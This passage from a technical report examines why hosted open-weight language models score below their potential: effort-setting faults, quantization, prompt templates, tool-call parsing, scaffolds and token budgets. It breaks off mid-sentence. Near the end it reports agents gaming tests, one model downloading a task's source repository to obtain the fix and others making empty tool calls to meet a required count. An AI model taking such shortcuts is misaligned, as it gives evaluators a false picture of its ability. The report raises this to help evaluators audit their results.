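The fault came to light when Artificial Analysis ran the model 32 times per host on the 2025 AIME problems, always requesting high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported median scores of 93.3% for six hosts, 83.3% for Amazon and 80.0% for Microsoft's Azure. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of the inference engine vLLM, which ignored the requested effort level and ran every request at medium. Microsoft updated the software, and within days Azure's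 median rose to 93.3%. The fault had lowered Azure's median by 13.3 points, or four of the 30 problems, with no change to the model's weights.

Amazon's median was 80.0% in the updated results, and nobody had publicly explained why by then. Epoch AI later found that Amazon Bedrock did not receive the right effort level from OpenRouter. This may be a separate fault, because it arose between the router and the host.

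Token counts can help reveal when a host doesn't apply the requested reasoning effort. An evaluator can send the same few dozen hard questions at low and high effort and compare the average reply lengths. If the averages are similar, the setting is probably not reaching the model. This comparison would miss a host that handled low requests correctly but served high requests at medium effort. To catch that, the evaluator also needs the average length at high effort from a reference deployment.

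The reasoning-token counts that hosts report can be wrong. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a small audit of six endpoints for two models, compared reported token counts with the returned text. On three third-party endpoints, the reported number of reasoning tokens was only 57% to 68% of the true number. An evaluator who compared those figures with a local run would wrongly suspect that the host had reduced reasoning effort. The total output counts, which determine the bill, were accurate on every endpoint, so it is safer to use the totals or to count the returned text with the model's own tokenizer.

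### Numerical precision

Many developers release weights in BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. Quantization rounds them to 8 or 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software stores a shared scale for each block of weights and rounds each weight to a multiple of it. For example, if a block contains the weights 0.70, 0.11 and −0.32, and the multiples are whole numbers from −7 to 7, a scale of 0.1 rounds the weights to 0.7, 0.1 and −0.3. If the block also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and the three weights would become 1, 0 and 0. Quantization methods differ mainly in how they limit the error from such outliers. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, for example, does this by using blocks of only 16 weights.

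Hosts have good reason to quantize. The developer Reflection released its 501-billion-parameter model Beam in three versions, which take up 934 GiB at 16 bits, 469 GiB at 8 bits and about 274 GiB at 4 bits (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). On four of NVIDIA's B300 chips, the 16-bit version leaves memory for only 213,000 tokens of context, while the smaller versions can use the full one million tokens. At the same speed per user, the 4-bit version on four chips handled up to six times as much traffic per chip as the 16-bit version on eight.

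Rounding to 8 bits usually causes no measurable loss in performance. Reflection's 8-bit version kept 99.93% of the 16-bit model's median benchmark score. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compared the two precisions on 32 benchmarks. The 8-bit version did better on 17 and worse on 15, with an average difference of less than a tenth of a point.

Careful 4-bit rounding lowers large models' scores only slightly on most tests. Beam's 4-bit version kept 98.98% of the median score. Reflection rounded only part of the network to 4 bits and used long agent sessions, the kind of work the model was built for, to help choose the rounding. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a loss of 0.74 points for a 375-billion-parameter model. The loss disappeared when the software rounded only the stored weights and kept intermediate values at 8 or 16 bits. These figures come from developers, who have a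 strong incentive to tune the process well, and a third-party host may use a cruder method.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) applied several quantization methods to the same models and found that the choice of method can matter a great deal. RTN rounds each weight to the nearest available value, while AWQ protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs.

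| Model and precision | Six reasoning tests | Three general tests | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 16-bit | 72.5% | 63.7% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit RTN | 61.2% | 65.3% | +43% |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit AWQ | 73.2% | 63.3% | +8% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit AWQ | 45.7% | 60.3% | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B, 16-bit | 74.8% | 73.0% | – |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit RTN | 75.6% | 72.3% | +43% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit AWQ | 74.1% | 71.7% | +14% |
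| Qwen3-30B, 3-bit AWQ | 68.4% | 68.7% | +33% |

An evaluator who used only the general tests would have concluded that plain rounding improved the smaller model. Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because each test had 100 questions or fewer. Lian and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so some of the extra length may come from repetitive loops that normal sampling would have broken.

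With the larger model, plain 4-bit rounding left accuracy intact but made the reasoning 43% longer. Under a tight output cap, the extra length could cut off responses that would otherwise have reached the correct answer. A host that both quantizes a model and caps its output can lower its score by more than either step would alone.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in the longer replies. On MATH-500, 3-bit AWQ cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 139 of its 265 wrong replies, compared with 19 of 72 at full precision. Rounding changed the next-token probabilities most where they were already spread over several options, and made words such as "wait"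 and "alternatively" more likely at those points. Lowering the scores of 50 such tokens shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average and mostly preserved accuracy. A local operator can easily make this adjustment, but a customer of a hosted model can make it only if the endpoint lets users alter token scores. Few serious operators would choose 3-bit weights for a model this small, however, and a 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4.0% on average from the same quantization.

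Reduced numerical precision can also hurt performance on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than 1% on average. With a common 4-bit format called NF4, Llama-3.1 70B's score fell by 59% on a test of finding facts in long multilingual texts, while Qwen-2.5 72B's rose by 0.6%. Losses grew with the length of the input and tended to be larger in languages other than English. These models date from 2024, so the figures don't transfer directly to current ones, but the difference between two models of similar size shows that one model's tolerance for reduced precision may not apply to another.

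Agent tasks may also be sensitive to quantization. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes failed quantization attempts whose damage showed up mostly in agentic coding and less in single-turn benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* cautions that its own tests used short contexts and do not establish accuracy at the full context window.

All of these comparisons ran on machines the researchers controlled. The token-count audit above also compared commercial endpoints. It used 30 maths problems that GLM-5.2 had solved at 8-bit precision and ran each three times per endpoint. Z.ai's own 8-bit endpoint solved 88 of 90, while the 4-bit endpoints of DeepInfra and Parasail solved 82 and 85. The 4-bit replies were typically 6% to 7% longer. Some hit the 65,536-token limit before reaching an answer, but too few for the difference between endpoints to be statistically significant. The comparison also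 favours the 8-bit endpoint because it used only problems that endpoint had already solved.

DeepSeek V4 Flash showed no consistent lengthening on 4-bit endpoints. DeepSeek trained the model for 4-bit weights, so serving it at 4 bits is not a downgrade. An endpoint's precision label is therefore informative only when compared with the precision the developer intended. A local operator with enough memory can always run a model released at 16 bits in its original form.

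### Prompt format

A host's chat template can change the text a model receives even when the user's question stays the same. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the model's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. If the template puts the system instructions inside the user's message, the model may give them less weight.

Small errors in prompt format can lower accuracy considerably. Some models are designed for text with a single marker at the very start. Pape and colleagues applied each model's template themselves and set Ollama to pass the text through unchanged, but it still added a second start marker. Removing the extra marker raised accuracy on school-level maths by 8.34 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 7.35 for the DeepSeek model. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no such marker.

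Local operators can print the exact tokens that enter the model and compare them with the developer's template, but customers of a hosted endpoint see only what they sent. The host may also add a system prompt. If that prompt told the model to answer briefly, the model might skip steps it needs to solve hard problems, and every reply would still end normally. Li and colleagues list altered prompts, extra safety layers and changed sampling defaults among the things that can differ between two endpoints with the same model name. Customers can partly check for hidden text by sending a very short message and comparing the number of input tokens the host reports with the number the published template would produce. A surplus of several hundred suggests hidden text, but the check will miss it if the host leaves its own additions out of the count.

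The API's request format can also affect results in conversations with several turns. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax found a 23-percentage-point difference between its own API format and the widely used Chat Completions format on tau-bench, a test in which a model serves simulated customers. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from its newer format. One likely cause is that Chat Completions often drops the model's earlier reasoning between turns, so the model has to work out its plan again.

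### Epoch AI's comparison of hosts

Around the end of 2025, Brand and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how much the choice of host matters with everything else held constant. They ran GPT-OSS 120B at all three effort levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B-A22B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905 Instruct on GPQA-Diamond, with four runs per host. They also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench. OpenRouter paid for requests sent through its service, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

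Every model's score differed between hosts, by varying amounts. Part of the difference came from failed requests. Brand and colleagues retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If 10% of requests kept failing, a model that got 75% of the rest right would score 67.5%. That rule makes sense for judging hosts but not models, and Epoch AI doesn't normally use it for its published model scores. Chance also affects the scores. Four runs of 198 questions give 792 answers, and at 75% accuracy the standard error is up to 1.5 points per host. Two hosts would have to differ by about four points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

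The comparison turned up several separate faults:

- Several hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
- AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through OpenRouter) returned some replies that were empty or broke off before the output limit.
- SiliconFlow, FriendliAI and Cerebras cut replies off below the limit they advertised, even when the request asked for more.
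- A few replies took longer than the ten minutes allowed, and a few models repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

Unannounced limits on output length cause evaluators the most trouble. An evaluator may read the host's documentation, request enough output tokens and still receive truncated answers. The evaluator can then find the real limit only from the token counts of those answers.

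GPT-OSS 120B needed more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run on GPQA-Diamond, even though the final answer is a single letter. Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras allowed fewer, so Brand and colleagues left them out of that test. The range of scores they report for this model therefore excludes the hosts whose caps would have lowered its score most.

Hosts served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Brand and colleagues say this fits a general pattern in which new releases have bugs that hosts fix over time. Evaluators who test a model soon after release therefore use its endpoints when they are least reliable, so early scores are the most likely to understate what the model can do.

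The May 2026 measurement study by Li and colleagues describes further faults that a grader could mistake for wrong answers. Some endpoints returned an empty reply with a success code, and others put an error message inside an apparently successful response. A program that checks only the code would grade both as failed answers instead of resending the question. Slow responses made up less than 0.3% of calls at some busy hosts and nearly 5% at others, which matters if the evaluator's program stops waiting after a fixed time. Several of the researchers work for the team behind AI Ping, which supplied the data, and they disclose this as a possible conflict of interest. The study did not measure accuracy or verify that hosts with the same model name ran the same weights.

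### Checking which model an endpoint serves

Comparing single replies can't settle whether a host runs the stated weights, since honest endpoints also produce different text from one run to the next. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed comparing whole collections of replies instead. An evaluator sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a reference deployment, then calculates

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

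Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the endpoint, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the reference, and $k$ measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are, for example by counting the positions where both have the same character. If the endpoint and the reference run the same model with the same settings, their replies resemble each other as much as replies from a single source do, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is larger than chance would explain, the evaluator shuffles the replies between the two groups several hundred times and recalculates the value each time. In 2024 the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models.

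Two papers describe cheaper tests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the characteristic biases that language models show when asked to pick something at random. A large sample of one-token answers can therefore identify a model without access to its token probabilities. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. Its reference fingerprints come from hosted endpoints, so it can show that two endpoints differ but not that either runs the released weights.

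Quantization is harder to detect than a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers a host that sends a share $\epsilon$ of requests to a 4-bit copy. If a question reveals the copy with probability $q$, the chance that $m$ questions all miss it is about $e^{-\epsilon q m}$. Keeping that chance below $\delta$ takes

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}$$

questions. With a small Qwen model and a question that allowed many different answers, $q$ was 0.42. If one request in ten went to the copy, about 72 questions would give a 95% chance of catching it. With a more predictable question, $q$ fell to 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05. The method couldn't detect small changes in temperature at all. More generally, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on outputs are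 often unreliable against realistic substitutions, and that many stronger methods need access hosts don't give.

Passing such a test does not show that an endpoint lets a model perform at its best. The audit of GLM-5.2 endpoints applied Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test to only the first 512 tokens of each reply, so an endpoint that cuts replies off at 16,000 tokens would pass, as would one whose model starts to loop after 30,000. Failing the test also doesn't show that the model performs much worse. DeepInfra's and Parasail's 4-bit endpoints both differed significantly from Z.ai's, but on the Endpoint Accuracy Index Parasail came close to the reference while DeepInfra fell far short.

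The most reliable checks also require a local deployment, which many evaluators rent access to avoid. Epoch AI says that detecting quantization takes a correctly configured local deployment, knowledge of the host's inference engine and control over settings such as the seed. An evaluator could rent machines for a few hours, run a sample of the benchmark on both the local deployment and the hosted endpoint, and use the endpoint for the rest only if scores, reply lengths and reasons for stopping all match. The result would hold only for that host at that time. The score of Azure's gpt-oss endpoint rose 13 points in a few days without a change of name, and a later update could also lower a score.

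## Tools and the software that runs an agent

An agent may call its model a hundred times in a task, and between calls other software acts on the model's output. The host runs some of that software and the evaluator runs the rest. A fault in either part can end a task the model could have finished, and the record may look as if the model made a mistake.

### The agent loop

Suppose an agent has to find out why a program fails one of its tests. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of each available tool, such as one that runs shell commands. The model reasons and then writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments (here, the command that runs the failing test). The call is only text until a parser finds it in the reply and converts it into a structured request. The scaffold then runs the command, adds the output to the record of the task and sends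 the model the full record, because the model remembers nothing between turns. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the run reaches a limit.

| Step | Who controls it when the evaluator uses an API | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions enter the prompt | Host | The endpoint rejects tools or uses an outdated chat template |
| The model writes a call | Host, through sampling and output limits | The call lacks a field or breaks off |
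| The parser reads the call | Usually the host | A usable call comes back as ordinary text |
| The tool runs | Evaluator | A time limit stops the command, or the tool has no network access |
| The result goes back to the model | Both | The scaffold cuts the output, or the earlier reasoning gets lost |
| The loop repeats | Evaluator | A turn limit stops the agent early |

The host controls every step of a demo on its website. If the demo can't execute code, a model that could solve the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi with a short program has to write out all 32,767 moves. If the demo can't browse, the model has to answer questions about recent events from what it learned in training. An operator with the weights can add both tools, and so can an API customer if the endpoint accepts tool calls. Missing tools are therefore a much bigger problem for tests run on demos than for tests run through an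 API.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much such additions help by reviewing published results for tool use, prompting, scaffolding, selection among several answers, and data generation. It expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have improved performance equally. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. The review included no new experiments, and some of the techniques involve fine-tuning, which changes the weights and so falls outside understatement as defined here. It also noted that these improvements are difficult to govern because many different actors could make them after a model's release.

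### Tool-call formats

Models learn to write tool calls in particular formats. JSON, the most common one, requires an escape character for every quotation mark and line break inside code, which makes long programs awkward to write. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an XML-style alternative that avoids this. It also describes a test of how well models follow the formats of five coding tools. GLM-4.7 wrote correct calls 100% of the time for one tool and 0% for another, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed between 87% and 100%.

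The same report compares the two formats within a single scaffold on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Switching from XML to JSON raised Kimi K2.5's score from 38.8% to 49.4% and lowered GLM-4.7's from 44.9% to 37.1%. With so few tasks, chance could explain much of either change. But an evaluator who uses one format for every model may well unknowingly favour some of them.

### Moonshot's vendor verifier

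Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, began testing other companies' endpoints after users complained about tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends about 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. It reports two numbers. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls whose contents match the structure that the tool requires. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's:

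$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of requests on which both call a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the host's copy does, and $FN$ the number on which only Moonshot's does. Random sampling keeps even a perfect copy well below 100%. When Moonshot ran its own API repeatedly on Kimi K2 0905, the similarity averaged 84%, so it accepts anything above 80% for that model. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

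| Kimi K2 0905 served by | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| vLLM (inference engine) | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| SGLang (inference engine) | at least 80% | 1,269 | 73.1% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
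| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Nebius's copy called tools about half as often as Moonshot's. Groq's copy wrote every call correctly but often differed from Moonshot's in when it made them. A host's result with one model also did not reliably predict its result with another. On the same day, DeepInfra scored 100% for schema accuracy on K2 0905 and 86.9% on K2 Thinking. Hosts' scores on K2 Thinking ranged from 83.1% to 100%.

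The effect of 72% schema accuracy on an agent depends on the scaffold. If one bad call ends the task and failures are independent, an agent that needs 20 calls completes its task about once in 700 attempts. If the scaffold reports the error and lets the model try again, each valid call takes 1.4 tries on average, so a task that needs 50 valid calls takes about 69 turns. The agent may still finish unless it reaches a turn limit first. The verifier scores single responses, so its figures don't directly show how often tasks fail.

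Many people run models locally with the two inference engines in the table. Someone who ran the downloaded weights in an unmodified engine would have done about as badly as a customer of the weakest hosts. K2 needs every earlier tool call in the record to have an identifier in a fixed form. If one is malformed, K2 tends to copy the mistake, and the parser then can't read the new call. Moonshot's own API automatically renames the identifiers before the input reaches the model, and Moonshot advises hosts to do the same. It also recommends constrained decoding, in which the software blocks any token that would break the required structure. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* adds that operators need a copy of K2 with an updated chat template. All these fixes are public, so a careful local operator can apply them.

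Moonshot later replaced the verifier with a broader one, released alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API therefore began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and checking that the customer's software returned the model's earlier reasoning. Further tests still found wide differences between hosts. The new verifier first checks whether an endpoint enforces the right settings. It then runs two tests with images, a maths test with replies of up to 98,304 tokens, the older tool-call test and a full coding-agent test. A complete run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

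Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own API as the standard. But outsiders can rerun most of the checks because Moonshot publishes the code and half of the tool-call requests. OpenRouter has since added a routing option called "exacto". According to the blogger Chaudhary, it sends requests only to hosts that do well on measures such as tool-calling accuracy. The option also covers gpt-oss-120b, a model on which some hosts lost much of their Endpoint Accuracy Index score because of tool calls.

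### Reasoning lost between turns

The 23-point gap that Epoch AI attributed to API formats comes from a test by MiniMax (2025) of its open-weight model M2. The test compared runs that kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns with runs that dropped it. It used τ²-bench, the successor to the original tau-bench.

| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
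| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

With the standard Chat Completions format, a scaffold could send messages, tool calls and results back to the model, but not the model's earlier reasoning. For example, an agent handling a refund might look up a booking, work out that an exception in the airline's rules applies, and ask the customer for a date. When the customer answers, the record contains the booking and the question but not the conclusion about the exception, so the model may reach a different conclusion.

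Losing its plan probably harms an agent's work least in software repair, because much of its progress is stored in the files. The model can reread the code and run the tests again, but in a customer-service conversation the plan may exist only in the reasoning.

Whether the scaffold returns the model's reasoning to it matters more than the choice of format. MiniMax's version of the Chat Completions format has an extra field for reasoning, and a scaffold that sends the field's contents back to the model keeps the reasoning. A scaffold that ignores the field would lose it, even on MiniMax's own endpoint or a local server.

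MiniMax published these figures without run counts or margins of error, in a post that recommends its own API. *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives M2 77.2% on τ²-bench, between MiniMax's two scores. Dropping reasoning plausibly hurts M2, and its scores fell on all five tests, but an evaluator shouldn't expect exactly the same 23-point drop on another set-up or with another model.

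### Turn limits and timeouts

Recent agents take many more turns than older ones. The average for the Qwen Team's model rose from 50 to 130 turns during training on software tasks, and the team allowed 300 in its tests. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page describes that model as stable over 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls. A demo that stopped every agent after 50 turns would miss most of this ability. As with output caps, a turn limit does not affect results on tasks that need fewer turns.

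Time limits work similarly, except that slow serving also uses up the time. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by roughly 5–10%. They tested closed models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether the weights are public.

An agent can reach a limit and still pass its task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 minutes for each software task and graded whatever they had produced by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks but still passed 65 of those 78. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered its score by about ten percentage points.

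Local machines can be slower than hosted ones. easel's *Providers* (2026), a small project with some incomplete runs, ran several copies of Qwen3.6-27B with the same agent loop. The hosted copy typically took 569 seconds per attempt and solved 55 of 89 tasks. An 8-bit copy on an Apple workstation typically took 930 seconds and solved 31 of the 81 it attempted. The project doesn't separate the effects of speed, precision and software faults.

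### The same weights under different scaffolds

An evaluator's choice of scaffold can make a model score well below what it can do, regardless of the host. In its review of benchmarking, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and that of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The test has 500 real software problems, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the underlying chart, in which the two models score between about 55% and 72% under three scaffolds.

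*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), Epoch AI's original review of the test, predates both models. It compares scaffolds for an older open-weight model, DeepSeek R1-0528. The model solved 33% of the problems with tools from a scaffold called SWE-agent. DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with Agentless, which leads a model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing a repair and checking it. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call the tools they were given, which made the run fail. Agentless depends less on a model's ability to call tools. But the two scores come from different teams, and some scaffolds also gain by generating several repairs and picking the best, so the 25-point gap may not be due to the tools alone.

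The Qwen Team did its own runs of five open-weight models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. The team used SWE-agent, which has special tools for viewing and editing files, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line.

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3% | 42.8% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0% | 32.4% | 13.6 |
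| GLM-4.7 | 45.1% | 39.4% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 42.7% | 38.7% | 4.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40.8% | 39.1% | 1.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks second with SWE-agent and last with mini-SWE-agent. On the easier SWE-bench Verified, its scores with the same two scaffolds differ by only three points (70.2% and 67.2%).

With newer models, a simple scaffold can do as well as one with more tools. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed faulty SWE-bench Pro tasks and then ran three open-weight models on the remaining 642. They compared mini-SWE-agent with Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing. Every model had a million-token context window and no cap on turns or reasoning.

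| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a better scaffold to help. But on the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 with every scaffold, and Kimi K3 did no better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. The choice of scaffold mattered most for Inkling, the weakest of the three models, but Pi's extra tools did not help it. The scaffold had a larger effect on Kimi K3's token use, which was 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent.

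The effect of the agent software also depends on the task. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks. It scored 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent and 34.3% with OpenCode, a difference of two tasks. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program from scratch, it scored 45.1% with mini-SWE-agent and 52.5% with OpenCode. Weaker models didn't consistently do better with OpenCode on this test, perhaps because they couldn't make good use of its extra features. Hu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and cut the test's limit from 1,000 steps to 300, so all of these scores may understate what the models can do.

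They also added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ProgramBench, four file tools raised the score by 3.5 points. Helper agents designed for the task, which for instance compared the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 4.5. General-purpose helpers lowered the score. Compressing the record of earlier steps lowered it by 3.9 points, though it cut the tokens sent to the model by 77%. An endpoint with a short context window can force a scaffold to compress this record, so a host's limit can make an agent perform worse without causing an error.

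Other comparisons also found that more tools are not always better. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, concludes that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works. On scientific tasks, *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that neither of two commercial scaffolds was consistently better across four models. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found differences of up to 28 points for a single model, the largest effect in this group.

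### A common scaffold or a tailored one

People who want to compare models usually run them all in the same scaffold. The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent, which gives each model a command line and no special tools. If each model had its own scaffold, a higher score might only mean that someone had put more work into the software around it. Epoch AI also warns that adjusting the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. Brand and Denain say that a scaffold tuned for SWE-bench may not help with other software work.

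Models tested in the same scaffold are not all equally suited to it. The Qwen Team found that training on records from one scaffold transferred only partly to others, so a model has an advantage if its developer trained it on a similar scaffold. DeepSeek-V3.2 came last of five models with mini-SWE-agent. That result is a fair comparison of the models in that scaffold, but it underestimates what an operator could get from DeepSeek-V3.2, since anyone could switch to SWE-agent and gain 13.6 points.

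Gupta and colleagues used one simple loop for all models and changed only a few details for each family, such as the format for editing files. For example, telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls improved their work, but Gemini and Grok, given the same instruction, often made empty calls until they reached the number. With these adjustments, the loop matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 cases, including results for GPT-OSS 120B and several open-weight Qwen models. An evaluator may therefore get close to a developer's own result without building an elaborate system for each model.

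A higher score from a more permissive scaffold doesn't always reflect greater ability. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the repository a task came from in 25 of 642 runs, which could have given it the finished repair. Gupta and colleagues found that leaked file histories in SWE-bench Pro had raised some scores by up to 6.9%. Evaluators who add tools to find a model's best performance need to read the records of successful runs to check how the agent succeeded.

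Someone choosing a coding assistant should look for results from the product they plan to use. To estimate what a capable operator could achieve, an evaluator should try several scaffolds, adapt the most promising one on practice tasks and then test it on new ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now includes results from Epoch AI's own simple loop and from products such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the simple loop, test environments and token limits together, and models' scores rose significantly.

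## Larger token budgets and repeated attempts

An agent with suitable tools and a good scaffold can still fail because it runs out of tokens. The token budget is the total number of tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task, across all its calls. Raising the budget and allowing more attempts are both forms of inference scaling, which improves results by using more computation when the model runs, without retraining it. Customers of a hosted endpoint can do this too if they pay for more calls, so a tight budget is usually the evaluator's choice, not the host's. Either way, the score understates what an operator with a larger budget could get from the same weights.

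### One long attempt or many separate ones

An operator can put extra computation into a single longer attempt or into several attempts that each start afresh.

A long attempt uses far more tokens than the model writes because the scaffold resends the full record at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 200,000 tokens long by the 200th turn, and the scaffold has sent 20.1 million tokens in total. At the $1.40 per million that most hosts charged for GLM-5.2's input, the attempt would cost $28. But many hosts charge much less for text their servers have already processed. *4DCodeBench* (2026), a test in which agents write code to recreate moving scenes, estimates the cost of its open-weight models by assuming that servers can reuse 95% of the input. On that assumption, the models averaged 39.6 million tokens and $2.01 per task.

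In the 200-turn example, the record outgrows a 131,072-token context window at about turn 131. With context compaction, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the earlier turns and replaces them with the summary, so the agent can continue. The summary may omit something the agent needs later, which could be why compression lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

Extra machines do little to shorten a long attempt, because each step depends on the one before. A model that writes 50 tokens per second needs about five and a half hours to write a million tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes tests in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up programs for AI chips. A hosted agent service that closed every session after an hour would make such a test impossible, while a local operator can let the agent run for as long as the machines are available.

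Separate attempts can run at the same time, so price and rate limits matter more than speed. The Decoder quotes costs per task of $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.32 for GLM-5.2. Fifty attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would therefore cost $2,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $16,000 with GLM-5.2. At 43,000 output tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 would generate 2.15 billion tokens, which would take about a day and a half on a host that limited each customer to a million output tokens a minute. Local operators face no such rate limit, but their hardware still limits how many tokens they can generate per second.

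### How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability $1-p$ and fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 5% on every task, one attempt per task solves 5% of the tasks on average, and 50 attempts per task solve 92%. A model with a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest also averages 5% with one attempt, but it can never solve more than half the tasks, however many attempts it gets.

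| Attempts per task | 5% chance on every task | 10% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

An evaluator who ran each task only once could not tell these models apart. The evaluator would need to run each task several times to see whether a model succeeds occasionally on all the tasks or repeatedly on the same few.

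A small number of attempts also says little about a large one. A task with a 5% chance of success produces ten failures in a row 60% of the time, so an agent that fails ten times may still be likely to succeed within fifty. When an evaluator has run $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

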